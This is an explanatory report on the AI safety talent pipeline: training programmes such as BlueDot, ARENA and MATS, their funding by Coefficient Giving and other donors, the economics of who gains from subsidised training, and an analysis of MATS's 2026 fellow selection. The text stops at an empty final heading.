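# Who gains from investment in AI safety training and talent pipelines?

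## How people are trained for AI safety work, and who pays

AI safety work is research, evaluation, policy or support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon or working out what goes on inside a neural network. The rest includes drafting rules, advising governments and running AI safety organisations. No standard degree leads to these jobs, and many people reach them through a sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs that insiders call the talent pipeline. Charities run most of the pipeline, and a handful of donors pay for it.

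The donors want advanced AI to go well for everyone. Their money first pays for training particular people, who then go to work for particular employers. Working out how much anyone else benefits takes some care.

In September 2025, the AI safety field had roughly 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical FTEs had been growing by about 21% a year. These figures come from a list of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, plus guesses from each one's website about how many staff work on safety. They therefore cover people at organisations known for AI safety, and leave out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do the same research without the label. One university centre had nearly twice as many technical staff as the list gave it. Some broad technology-ethics institutes were overcounted because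 the list included staff who mostly work on other things, but the total of 1,100 is probably still too low.

A full recount for 2026 is hard to find. In March, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. That guess relies largely on staffing at the big AI companies, so it doesn't contradict the wider count. If the 21% trend has held, there should now be between 750 and 800 technical FTEs.

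### From a free course to a first job

People usually start with a course such as BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which is free and online. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria put the time at about 25 hours. Participants finish with a certificate and some idea of which kind of work to try next. BlueDot also teaches a more technical course through live group discussions, and recommends taking the strategy course first.

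BlueDot has trained 12,000 people, more than ten times the number of full-time-equivalent workers in the whole field, so most of them must be doing something else. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* page puts the number now working on the problem in the hundreds. The training can still be useful to someone who doesn't join the field, because a course takes only 25 hours and can show them that the work doesn't suit them.

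Bootcamps train people who can already program. One of them, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), lasts four to five weeks in London, and its first week is an optional review of how neural networks work (ARENA, 2025). Participants need Python and some university mathematics, and ARENA covers their travel, visas, accommodation and meals, according to Larkin (2026) in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*. The intake is small, with 26 people attending the eighth round in person in May and June (ARENA, 2026).

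ARENA also publishes its whole curriculum for free. Those who attend the bootcamp get a month of full-time study in the company of others, in an office shared with several safety organisations. Some alumni go straight into engineering jobs at Apollo Research or METR, both independent evaluators (organisations that test AI models and are separate from the developers), or at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Others go on to the next kind of programme.

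A fellowship is a paid, mentored placement of a few months that ends in a piece of research or policy work. Fellowships differ mostly in length and in how they organise the work. Pivotal (2026) takes about 25 people to London for nine weeks, gives each a weekly meeting with an outside mentor, and extends strong projects by up to six months. ERA runs for ten weeks in Cambridge. LASR Labs runs for 13 weeks, with a stipend of £11,000 in summer 2026, and puts fellows into small teams that take a project through to publication. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted half the papers from LASR Labs' spring 2025 cohort. The Astra Fellowship, at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month. SPAR is part-time and remote, so people can fit it around a job or a degree. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the best known on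 the policy side. Its summer 2027 fellowships in London and Washington include a track for people in communications, operations and programme management, who tend to be overlooked when people talk about "researchers".

A fellow leaves with a paper and a mentor who can vouch for them, and in a field this small the reference may be worth as much as the paper.

Some companies that develop AI models run their own fellowships. The doctorate is by far the longest route, at four years or more, and employers outside AI safety also recognise it. People don't go through these stages in a fixed order. Some LASR alumni go on to a PhD, some doctoral students take a bootcamp halfway through, and many people skip the early stages.

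The later stages of training have also been getting longer. MATS, the largest of the fellowships, now also offers a salaried residency of six months to two years. Larkin lists the pay at $155,000 to $285,000 a year, for up to 30 people annually. At that pay, it is hard to say whether residents are still in training or already employed.

### What one place contains

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) publishes more about its terms and its money than most programs. For summer 2026, it offered fellows 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely, with housing, meals, travel, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 to spend on computing power for experiments. The cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors is the largest so far, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Stipends and computing for that many fellows come to about $3.2 million, not counting housing, meals and travel.

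Each fellow works on a research project under one or more mentors from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and from UK AISI. A research manager employed by MATS checks in regularly and helps when a project gets stuck. Fellows write a research plan partway through and present a poster at the end.

About three quarters of MATS fellows continue after week 12 into an extension of six to 12 months, and MATS (2026) estimated that the extension makes up around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Much of the money also goes to the extension. At the rates MATS (2026) advertised for its autumn cohort (a stipend of $7,680 a month, plus $8,000 a month for compute), a six-month extension pays a fellow about $46,000, three times the summer stipend. Any estimate of what it costs to train a MATS fellow will be much too low if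 it leaves out the extension.

The terms have also improved quickly. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS lists a stipend of $19,200 and a compute budget of $24,000. It allowed up to $16,000 a month for compute on technical tracks (MATS, 2026).

Mentors' time is harder to price. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, so a cohort of 120 takes up about 1,400 hours of meetings over 12 weeks, or fewer where a mentor sees several fellows at once. The mentors are experienced researchers whose employers would also like them to spend that time on their own work. An organisation's supervision capacity is the number of juniors these researchers can guide without loss of quality, and donors can't increase it just by giving more money.

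Mentors also benefit. In one large group of MATS projects, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere pitch the ideas at the start, and most of the summer's work then goes into questions they already wanted answered.

### Who pays

The dominant donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It gives away mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, some of it through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025, of which about $20.0 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. For 2024, it lists about $6.2 million in cash gifts from all donors.

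The same source funds most of the other programmes. Good Ventures records a grant of $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact. Constellation, which hosts Astra, received $16.75 million in two grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation programmatic activities and operating expenses*, though that also covers research and workshops. Open Philanthropy gave ERA $2.3 million for its 2025 fellowships. ARENA received about $1.04 million in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* entry, a copy of the funder's grant record. Extensions get their own grants, such as the $2.3 million that Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2025) lists for continuing projects from the winter 2024–25 cohort.

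Coefficient Giving also does some of the teaching. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page lists members of the funder's technical AI safety team among the mentors, including one who makes grants for technical work. Fellows in that stream get to know someone who may later decide on their funding, a benefit that stipend figures don't include.

The other donors give much less to AI safety training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers $34.3 million, but only $289,000 of that was for MATS and $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects. The announcement lists $756,000 for GovAI, of which $696,000 depended on other donors matching the gift. SFF planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises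 wealthy donors but also has its own funds. Its *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, some of them in field-building (recruiting and training people).

Training is a modest part of what these donors spend on AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), many of whose figures are best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025, about 70% of the total from all the funders it covers. Gifts to MATS were about a twentieth of that $400 million. The bulletin expects Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving to reach $1 billion in 2026. It also expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in this area in 2025. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on how well an AI developer does.

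Developers' main contribution to MATS is the mentors' time, and they give very little that appears in its accounts. The gifts that MATS assigns a value to are $35,000 of credits from Anthropic in late 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 of access to OpenAI's products in 2026.

Government funding is even harder to identify in the figures. UK AISI supplies mentors, and ordinary science budgets support many doctoral students, but neither appears as a grant to a pipeline programme. Some of the philanthropic money goes directly to universities. For example, the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years.

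### Private gains and gains in safety work

Trainees get money, skills and contacts, but give up other uses of their time. Unsuccessful applicants also put in time and get much less. An employer that hires a former fellow gets someone whose training it didn't pay for, while a rival that wanted the same person has to look elsewhere or offer more. Senior researchers gain assistants and co-authors but lose time. Universities may gain students with research experience, or lose them to better-paid fellowships. Funders hope their money will make the public safer, but the public has no say in any of these arrangements.

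Economists use "incidence" to mean who ultimately benefits from a subsidy, regardless of who receives it first. Working out the incidence of spending on AI safety training requires separating some things that success stories tend to combine.

Suppose Priya, a software engineer at an advertising firm, finishes a fellowship and gets the only opening at an independent evaluator, at better pay than before. The new job is a private gain for her. The *counterfactual effect* of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the evaluator would have hired Priya anyway, the fellowship's effect on her career is close to zero.

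Now suppose Priya did need the fellowship, and that without her the job would have gone to Tom, who was nearly as good. This is an example of *displacement*, in which a trained person takes a post that another suitable person would have filled. The gain in safety work is then only how much better Priya does the job than Tom would have, plus any safety work Tom does elsewhere. If Tom finds another post in the field, the field has one more worker. If he takes a job in advertising instead, the field has no additional worker, and a donor has mostly paid for Priya to replace Tom.

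ARENA's fifth round is an example of the first problem. When it ended, eight participants had confirmed offers of full-time technical safety work, but ARENA itself pointed out that most of them already had those offers when the bootcamp began. The same caution applies to the headline figure on MATS's website, that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, because it doesn't estimate how many would be working in it without MATS.

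Displacement is harder to observe, because nobody keeps a record of the people who would otherwise have been hired, but the size of the field gives a reason to take it seriously. Growth of 21% a year on about 620 technical FTEs adds some 130 posts a year. MATS alone took 120 fellows in one summer and has since moved to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). The comparison is rough, because some fellows work on policy, some posts open when people leave, and around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams, which adds jobs for others. Still, if people finish training faster than posts open, many of them will be competing for the same jobs.

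## The economics of who captures the value of training

Economists were debating who gains from training long before AI safety fellowships existed. In 1912 Arthur Pigou warned that firms would train too few people, because a trained worker can leave for an employer that paid nothing towards the training. Fifty years later Gary Becker was much less worried, and most later work either builds on his argument or tries to identify where it fails.

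### General and firm-specific training

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguished two kinds of training. General training is worth as much to other employers as to the one that provides it. For example, a machinist who learns the trade in the army can use it in a steel or aircraft firm. Firm-specific training makes people more productive only at the employer that provides it. At an independent evaluator, learning to design good tests for dangerous AI abilities would be mostly general training, while learning to use the evaluator's own software would be specific.

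Suppose an evaluator hires Priya, the engineer from the advertising firm, and trains her itself. If she spent all her time working, her work would be worth $8,000 a month. Training her costs $3,000 a month, partly in work she doesn't get done and partly in a colleague's time. Afterwards, her work is worth $11,000 a month to this evaluator and its rivals. In a competitive labour market the rivals will bid up to $11,000 for her, so the evaluator must pay that too, and it never earns back the cost of the training. It will therefore train her only if she bears that cost, by accepting $5,000 a month while she learns.

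In Becker's model of general training, the wage during training (W) equals what the worker could have produced (MP) minus the full cost of the training (C), or W = MP − C. Since the trainee pays the cost and keeps the whole return, she has good reason to buy the right amount, and nobody needs to subsidise her unless she can't save or borrow enough to get by on low pay. With firm-specific training, rivals have no reason to bid for the new skill, so the firm can earn its money back and will share the cost.

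In AI safety, donors cover most of the cost of training. Much of what a fellowship teaches is useful to many employers, so on Becker's account the financial benefit should go almost entirely to the fellows, as higher pay later. Employers that hire them would gain nothing, because they would have to pay fellows the full value of their work.

Becker's argument leaves out an important benefit of safety work, which is the protection it could give to people who don't employ safety workers. If the work prevents a disaster, most of the people it protects will have paid nothing for it, while wages reflect what employers will pay. Even a perfectly competitive market could therefore produce too little safety work. This is a good reason for donors to fund it, but it doesn't settle whether they should pay for training or for jobs.

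### Why employers pay for general training anyway

Employers often pay for general training, even though Becker's argument implies that they shouldn't. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) begins with German apprenticeships, which follow a set curriculum and end in an outside exam. A 1991 survey put the full cost of an apprentice at about 29,600 marks a year and the value of the apprentice's work at 11,700, a net cost to the firm of about 17,900 marks. Acemoglu and Pischke then tried assumptions much more favorable to Becker's argument, leaving out the cost of part-time trainers and supposing that skilled workers produce twice what they earn. Under these assumptions, smaller firms made a net gain, but firms with 500 or more employees still lost about 7,600 marks a year on each apprentice.

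Their explanation is that pay often rises less than productivity. Say that training raises the value of Priya's work from $8,000 to $11,000 a month, but her pay only from $7,000 to $8,500. The evaluator's monthly profit from employing her goes up from $1,000 to $2,500, so it will pay for the training if the extra $1,500 a month covers the cost before she leaves. The gap between her pay and the value of her work has to widen as she learns. If it were always $2,000, however skilled she became, the evaluator would make the same profit whether it trained her or not. According to *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?* (2004), firms have more reason to pay for training if pay also shrinks as a share of what the worker produces, but this isn't necessary.

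Pay might lag in this way for several reasons. Changing jobs is a nuisance and replacing staff is expensive, so workers and employers both gain from staying together and tend to split those gains. Skills also interact, so Priya's general research skills are worth more to an evaluator whose systems she already knows, and no rival can offer her that combination.

One reason employers pay for training is that they know their workers' ability better than other employers do. After a year, an employer knows which of its recruits are good. Other employers can't tell, and they make cautious offers because some job seekers were let go by their last employer. A good worker has no easy way to prove that she is good, so her employer can keep her while paying her less than she is worth. If training helps able people most, it widens the gap between their worth and their pay, which gives the employer a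 reason to fund it.

Some direct evidence suggests that employers keep part of the return on training. In two American surveys that Acemoglu and Pischke discuss, the productivity gains that employers reported from training were about ten times the gains in pay. The productivity figures were employers' own ratings, so the factor of ten is unreliable, but productivity probably did rise more than pay.

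AI safety fellowships make ability easier to see, through the fellow's paper and the mentor's reference. This should help fellows capture more of the value of their training, but it also gives employers less reason to do the training themselves. A company that runs its own fellowship has an advantage over other employers, because it watches each fellow for months and can make an offer before anyone else knows how good they are.

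### Hiring without having paid for training

If employers generally pay trained people less than they are worth, an employer that hires someone from a rival profits from training that the rival paid for. This is close to Pigou's worry, and Stevens (1994), in *A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition*, showed that it does the most damage at intermediate levels of competition. An employer with no rivals has nobody to lose its trainees to. Very many rivals bid pay up to its full value, so workers collect the whole return and will pay for the training, as Becker thought. With only a few rivals, a trained worker may well leave, but the bidding is too weak to get her full value, and her new employer keeps the difference. Firms then train too few people and spend too much on skills that are useful only to themselves.

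Specialised AI safety work probably falls in this middle range, with a modest number of evaluators, nonprofits and companies hiring from the same small pool. The problem is worse when other employers don't know how good a worker is. *General Training by Firms, Apprentice Contracts, and Public Policy* (Malcomson, Maw and McCormick, 2002) points out that workers who quit then can't get paid their full worth elsewhere, so the benefit again goes to the new employer.

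When a donor pays for a fellowship, no employer has to fear losing its investment, and more people get trained. But every employer that hires a fellow then gains from training it didn't pay for, like Stevens's rival firm, and this includes companies rich enough to have paid for the training themselves. If employers are instead subsidized to do the training, and nobody can check how much they provide, Acemoglu and Pischke note that they may keep the subsidy and provide only what they would have provided anyway.

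Losing trained staff to rivals may not justify a subsidy. *Does Poaching Distort Training?* (Moen and Rosén, 2004) found no distortion where firms and workers can coordinate well, for example through long-term contracts. Without such contracts, people change jobs too often and get too little general training, but a training subsidy makes matters worse in the paper's model. The case for subsidising AI safety training therefore has to rest mainly on the public benefit of the work, which is a much stronger reason than employers' complaints about losing people.

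### How a subsidy divides between pay and people

Simple supply and demand shows how this works for a whole field. Let w be the percentage change in pay and L the percentage change in the number of people employed. If pay rises by 1%, the number of people willing to do the work rises by e%, and the number that employers want to hire falls by n%. These are the elasticities of supply and demand. Training adds s% to the number of suitable people available at any given pay, and grants for posts add d% to the number that employers want at any given pay. Then:

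Supply: L = e·w + s

Demand: L = d − n·w

Setting the two equal gives the change in pay, and putting that back into either line gives the change in employment:

w = (d − s) / (e + n)

L = (e·d + n·s) / (e + n)

This section uses e = 0.2 and n = 1 as illustrative values, and its argument does not depend on their being right for AI safety. A low e means that higher pay attracts few extra people, at least for some years. If employers have a fixed budget for salaries, n is 1, because paying everyone 1% more means employing 1% fewer people.

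If grants raise demand by 10%, pay rises by 8.3% and employment by only 1.7%. If training raises supply by 10%, pay falls by 8.3% and employment rises by 8.3%.

If a field has 1,000 people who each earn $100,000 and donors add $10 million a year for salaries, about $8.3 million goes to higher pay for the people already there. The field gains about 17 workers, at roughly $600,000 a year each. If the donors instead train 100 new people, employment rises by about 83. At the rates MATS advertised in 2026, the stipend and computing budget for a summer fellow who stays on for six months come to about $120,000, excluding housing and staff. Training 100 people would therefore cost $12 million, a one-time cost of about $145,000 for each additional worker. Training looks much cheaper on these figures, but they assume that none of the 100 trainees could have done the work otherwise. If half of them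 could have, the cost per additional worker doubles.

The result also depends heavily on the elasticities:

| Supply elasticity (e) | Demand elasticity (n) | Effect of 10% more demand | Effect of 10% more trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | pay +8.3%, employment +1.7% | pay −8.3%, employment +8.3% |
| 2 | 1 | pay +3.3%, employment +6.7% | pay −3.3%, employment +3.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | pay +25%, employment +5% | pay −25%, employment +5% |

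The same formula gives a rough measure of displacement. Of every 100 people that training adds to the supply, a net 100 × e/(e + n) don't add to employment. That is 17 in the first row and 67 in the second, where people move in and out of the field easily, so lower pay sends many elsewhere. If donors paid for a fixed number of posts whatever the salary, n would be zero and displacement would be complete.

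### What happened to scientists' pay

The best-known evidence that research money can turn into higher pay is Goolsbee (1998). *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* compared the pay of US scientists and engineers, as recorded in a large household survey, with changes in government spending on research and development (R&D). The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Most R&D spending goes on salaries, and a country can't produce many more physicists at short notice.

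Between 1980 and 1984, during a defence build-up, federal R&D spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Studies that count the extra spending as extra research may therefore overstate the effect of R&D policy by 30 to 50%. Employers without government money also had to pay more for the same people, so they could afford less research.

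Electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers gained too, but civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. So a general rise in engineers' pay can't explain the gains. But a military build-up also means buying more aircraft, so some of the rise for aeronautical engineers may have come from those purchases rather than from research.

Goolsbee's figures provide a rough check on the value of 0.2 for e. If demand for physicists had risen by the full 11%, a 6.2% rise in pay would imply a supply elasticity of nearly 0.8 (keeping n at 1). But the government funded only part of the demand for physicists. If total demand rose by about 7.4%, the elasticity would be 0.2. Either value means that more than half of the extra money went into pay.

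Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, used Goolsbee's result to argue that American policy had been subsidising the wrong side of the market. Spending on researchers can rise because their pay rises, without producing any more research. Romer calculated that raising R&D by 1% of GDP, then about $100 billion a year, would take roughly 500,000 more workers, and asked where they would come from.

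Universities didn't seem to be supplying more scientists and engineers. American undergraduates earned about as many computer science degrees in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s, despite the arrival of the personal computer and the internet. Romer blamed this partly on universities, which had reasons to keep science courses small and hard, and partly on poor information. When a research assistant wrote to 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, none sent figures on what its graduates earned, while seven of ten business schools included them in the application packet. Foreign students responded much more strongly than Americans, and their share of American master's degrees in engineering rose from 22% in 1975 to 39% in 1995. Romer proposed paying universities to train more science undergraduates, setting exams to measure what they had learned, and creating a new kind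 of graduate fellowship.

Romer also considered a possible defence of demand subsidies, that research needs equipment as well as people and a subsidy can buy more equipment. He answered that subsidising equipment directly would be much cheaper, since it made up only 5 to 7% of university research spending. In AI safety, equipment can be a much larger share of the cost. The computing budget that MATS lists for fellows starting in January 2027 is larger than their stipend, so a grant to an AI safety group can pay for a good deal more research even if it adds no researchers.

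Dutch evidence casts doubt on another reply, that higher pay eventually draws in more people. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied firms between 1997 and 2004 and found that a 10% increase in the share of R&D wages covered by a tax scheme raised those wages by about 2%. The long-run effect was slightly larger, at 2.4%, but it should have been smaller if higher pay had drawn in many more workers.

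Later research is more favorable to demand subsidies in general. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviewed about 20 years of studies and concluded that grants and tax breaks increase private R&D and have positive effects on innovation and employment, though the estimates are less certain for effects later in the process. Goolsbee's result probably means that grants buy much less than their face value suggests, but still buy something.

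### Whether a small field behaves like science as a whole

A country's stock of physicists changes slowly. AI safety is tiny by comparison and can recruit from millions of programmers, some of whom need only a few months of training. For junior posts, e could therefore be far above 0.2, which would make the second row of the table the better guide. In that case, grants for posts would add twice as many workers as training the same percentage of new people. Experienced research leads take years to develop, so a low e is quite plausible for them.

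Many people in the field also care about the work itself. Someone who would do safety research for $80,000 is no more available at $100,000, so raising salaries may mostly reward people who would have joined anyway. People who care about the work are also less likely to leave when pay falls, so a trained newcomer displaces fewer of them. Both effects suggest a low elasticity of labor supply, e. However, some people who want to do the work may be unable to afford rent in London or Berkeley until the salary reaches a certain level.

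A bigger problem is that the model assumes pay always adjusts until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one. Nonprofit salaries may hardly change when more people apply. If suitable people are already waiting for jobs at the current salary, the conclusion reverses, because each new post adds a worker without raising salaries, while more training only adds to the number of people waiting. Whether those people are suitable and whether anyone has time to supervise them therefore matter more than the exact value of e.

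### Who should gain, on this theory

Trainees should gain, because donors pay to teach them skills that employers will reward. They will gain less as programmes grow, since each new cohort competes with the one before. The gain should be largest for skills that are also useful in capabilities work (work that mainly makes AI systems more powerful or useful), because the best outside offers are likely to be for that work.

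An employer that pays for general training can expect to gain the least from it, unless it learns who is good before its rivals do or gets useful work from people while they learn. Rival employers gain more because they can hire the same people without paying to train them, and a larger supply of trained people holds down the salaries they have to offer. But employers lose out when donors fund jobs at other organisations. An evaluator without a grant has to match the salaries of one that has a grant, just as unsubsidised American firms had to pay more for engineers.

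Training programmes are likely to hurt junior staff already in the field by bringing in people who can do their jobs. In a growing field this would probably mean smaller raises, which few people would notice as a loss. Grants to their employers should help them. Howell and Brown, in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, compared small American firms that narrowly won government R&D grants with firms that narrowly missed out. The grants led firms to hire more staff, but raised pay only for people who were already there, and most for those who had been there longest. According to a summary of the study by IZA, a labour economics institute, many of these employees had accepted low pay while money was short, on the understanding that they would get more later. Young nonprofits may well work the same way.

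Senior staff should gain from both kinds of spending. New juniors need direction from experienced researchers, so training more juniors raises demand for them without adding to their number for several years. When e is low, most of that extra demand leads to better pay and more bargaining power for senior staff.

Funders get no money back, but a funder that also pays salaries benefits when training makes hiring cheaper. In the example above, the same $100 million salary budget employs about 83 more people. Coefficient Giving, the dominant donor, is well placed to collect that saving when fellows join the nonprofits it supports. When they join a frontier developer, any saving on salaries goes to the company. A funder can also pay for both training and jobs. If supply and demand each rise by 10%, the formula gives 10% more people employed at the same pay, whatever the elasticities, but only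 once the training is finished.

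## Competition for places and for grants

Far more people want fellowships than can get them, and the programmes compete for money from a few donors. Applicants bear much of the burden of this competition, mostly in unpaid time. Mentors and grantmakers strongly influence who benefits from training, because they choose the people and the projects.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS (2026) analysed its summer 2026 selection in unusual detail, using internal application records, mentors' ratings of earlier fellows and a survey of alumni. The analysis names no author, but few people outside MATS could have had those records, and its purpose was to help design the next round. Some of the working notes seem to have been written by an AI coding agent. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables, so the counts are more trustworthy than the conclusions. For example, MATS's *How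 has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says that the share of applicants at bachelor's level grew, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%.

In earlier rounds of MATS, each "stream" (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own applicants. In summer 2026, all applicants first went through a central process. They described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as policy or empirical research (mostly experiments on AI models). A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against written criteria. MATS meant to pass the top 600 or so to mentors but passed on 804, partly because it included some people with lower scores. Mentors then set tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted.

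MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the automated screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got at least a test or an interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on a mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The 63 people who appeared on a ranking but got no offer went on a waiting list.

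About three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, where the score was:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they had chosen, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A research score of 3 therefore added 1.5 points to the total of an applicant with directly relevant experience, but only 0.9 for one with distant experience. Software engineering made up about a tenth of the total, so the second applicant would have had to score almost six points higher on it to make up the difference.

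In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant for the following round reports having three papers in mathematics and automated planning and an internship at a large software company, but having studied very little AI safety. The summer formula would probably have given that research less than full weight.

The formula mostly rewards people who have already done research close to AI safety. They are likely to do well at MATS, but also more likely to have found a way into the field without it. A programme seeking the largest counterfactual effect might be more generous to capable people from elsewhere, even if some of them did worse. References have a similar effect, because those from people at AI safety organisations helped applicants most in getting in.

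### How well the selection works

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that, in the empirical track, a random applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a random applicant whom they didn't rank 82% of the time. This figure partly reflects the score's own effect on who reached a mentor, since most people with low scores never did. Among applicants who did reach mentors, the score predicted mentors' choices less well, and the figure falls to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

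Mentors also want different skills, so a single score has to be a compromise. Those who study the inner workings of neural networks favour mathematics and research skills, while those who work on controlling and overseeing AI systems favour software engineering and soft skills.

It is harder to predict whether the people chosen will go on to do good work. In three earlier cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings. Everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort.

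The test may still be useful despite these results. MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, most of whom had good test scores, and a test can weed out weak applicants without separating the strong ones. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who is best among professional basketball players, because most of them are tall. The ratings are also crude, since a mentor who likes a fellow tends to give high marks for everything.

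Tougher competition hasn't clearly produced better fellows. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment from MATS on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS also said that fellows' technical ability had risen consistently, citing mentors' ratings among other measures. Yet the 2026 analysis found that average ratings had stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Mentors may expect more than they used to, or most of the improvement may have come before those cohorts.

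### Low acceptance rates and empty places

Other programmes are at least as selective. Pivotal Research accepts about 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many technical fellowships accept less than 3%, based on its author's then-unpublished research. It nevertheless forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from such fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of FTEs in the whole field in September 2025. Some people may be counted twice because they do a second fellowship.

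Acceptance rates make getting in somewhere look harder than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone who applied to seven, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have a 19% chance of at least one offer. But the chances aren't independent, and strong applicants collect several offers while many others get none. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, a 2024 applicant describes getting offers from five mentors and then choosing to do something else.

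Despite all these applications, *Talent Constraints* found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Some policy programmes may not get enough applicants who meet the basic requirements. Other programmes may leave a place empty rather than accept someone they have doubts about, since a struggling fellow takes up a mentor's time and can damage the programme's reputation. Places also depend on particular mentors, so one mentor can have too many good applicants while another has none. When a strong applicant turns down an offer late, the next person on the list may already have gone elsewhere.

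Late refusals are less of a problem for MATS, which made 126 offers for about 120 places and had a waiting list half as long as its list of offers. At a smaller programme, two or three late refusals could leave a tenth of the places empty.

### What applicants pay

One applicant to seven programmes recorded spending about 61 hours on the applications. An earlier MATS round took about 22 hours: four for the general form, 13 for questions from individual mentors, two for a coding test and three for a test set by a mentor. MATS made no offer. Astra took another 15.5 hours, even though it accepted the same coding test, and ERA took 3.5. Both made offers.

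These times allow a rough estimate of how long MATS's summer 2026 applicants spent applying. If all 2,203 spent four hours on the general form, the 804 who reached mentors spent another 13, and the 519 whom mentors advanced spent three more on a test, they put in about 20,800 hours in total, or 165 for each offer. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth about $1 million, compared with $1.8 million for the whole cohort's summer stipends. People who got no offer would have put in 88% of the hours. The applicant may have been unusually thorough, but even half the time would be substantial, and none of it appears in MATS's accounts.

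Some of this time is useful to applicants, who can reuse their answers and get practice in working out a research proposal. But the number of places is fixed in any one round, so an extra evening spent polishing an application mostly helps one person take a place from another. Programmes can reduce the time spent by asking for less at the start. Pivotal shortened its main form so that most people should finish in under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor, and sets longer tasks only for those it shortlists.

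A mistaken rejection also harms mainly the applicant. When MATS turns down someone who would have done well, it usually has another good candidate for the place, so it loses little. The rejected applicant loses months of paid training and may not find out how close they came. Some programmes tell people when they narrowly missed out, while others send everyone they reject the same short message.

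A small group from the summer 2026 round suggests that MATS's scored application stage rejects some capable applicants. Neel Nanda, a mentor at Google DeepMind, runs his own selection alongside MATS's. Fourteen of his trainees had failed the scored stage, but eight of them still ended up on a mentor's ranking, mostly his. Nanda already knew something about these trainees, so the result doesn't imply that more than half of all rejected applicants are good enough.

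About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. MATS attributes most of the difference to the early stages, but among applicants who reached the mentors, 25.9% of returning applicants were still ranked, compared with 14.6% of first-timers. Returning applicants may have learned more about AI safety or about how to fill in the application, and the weakest may not have reapplied. Applying repeatedly is easier for people who can afford to wait.

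### Who can't compete

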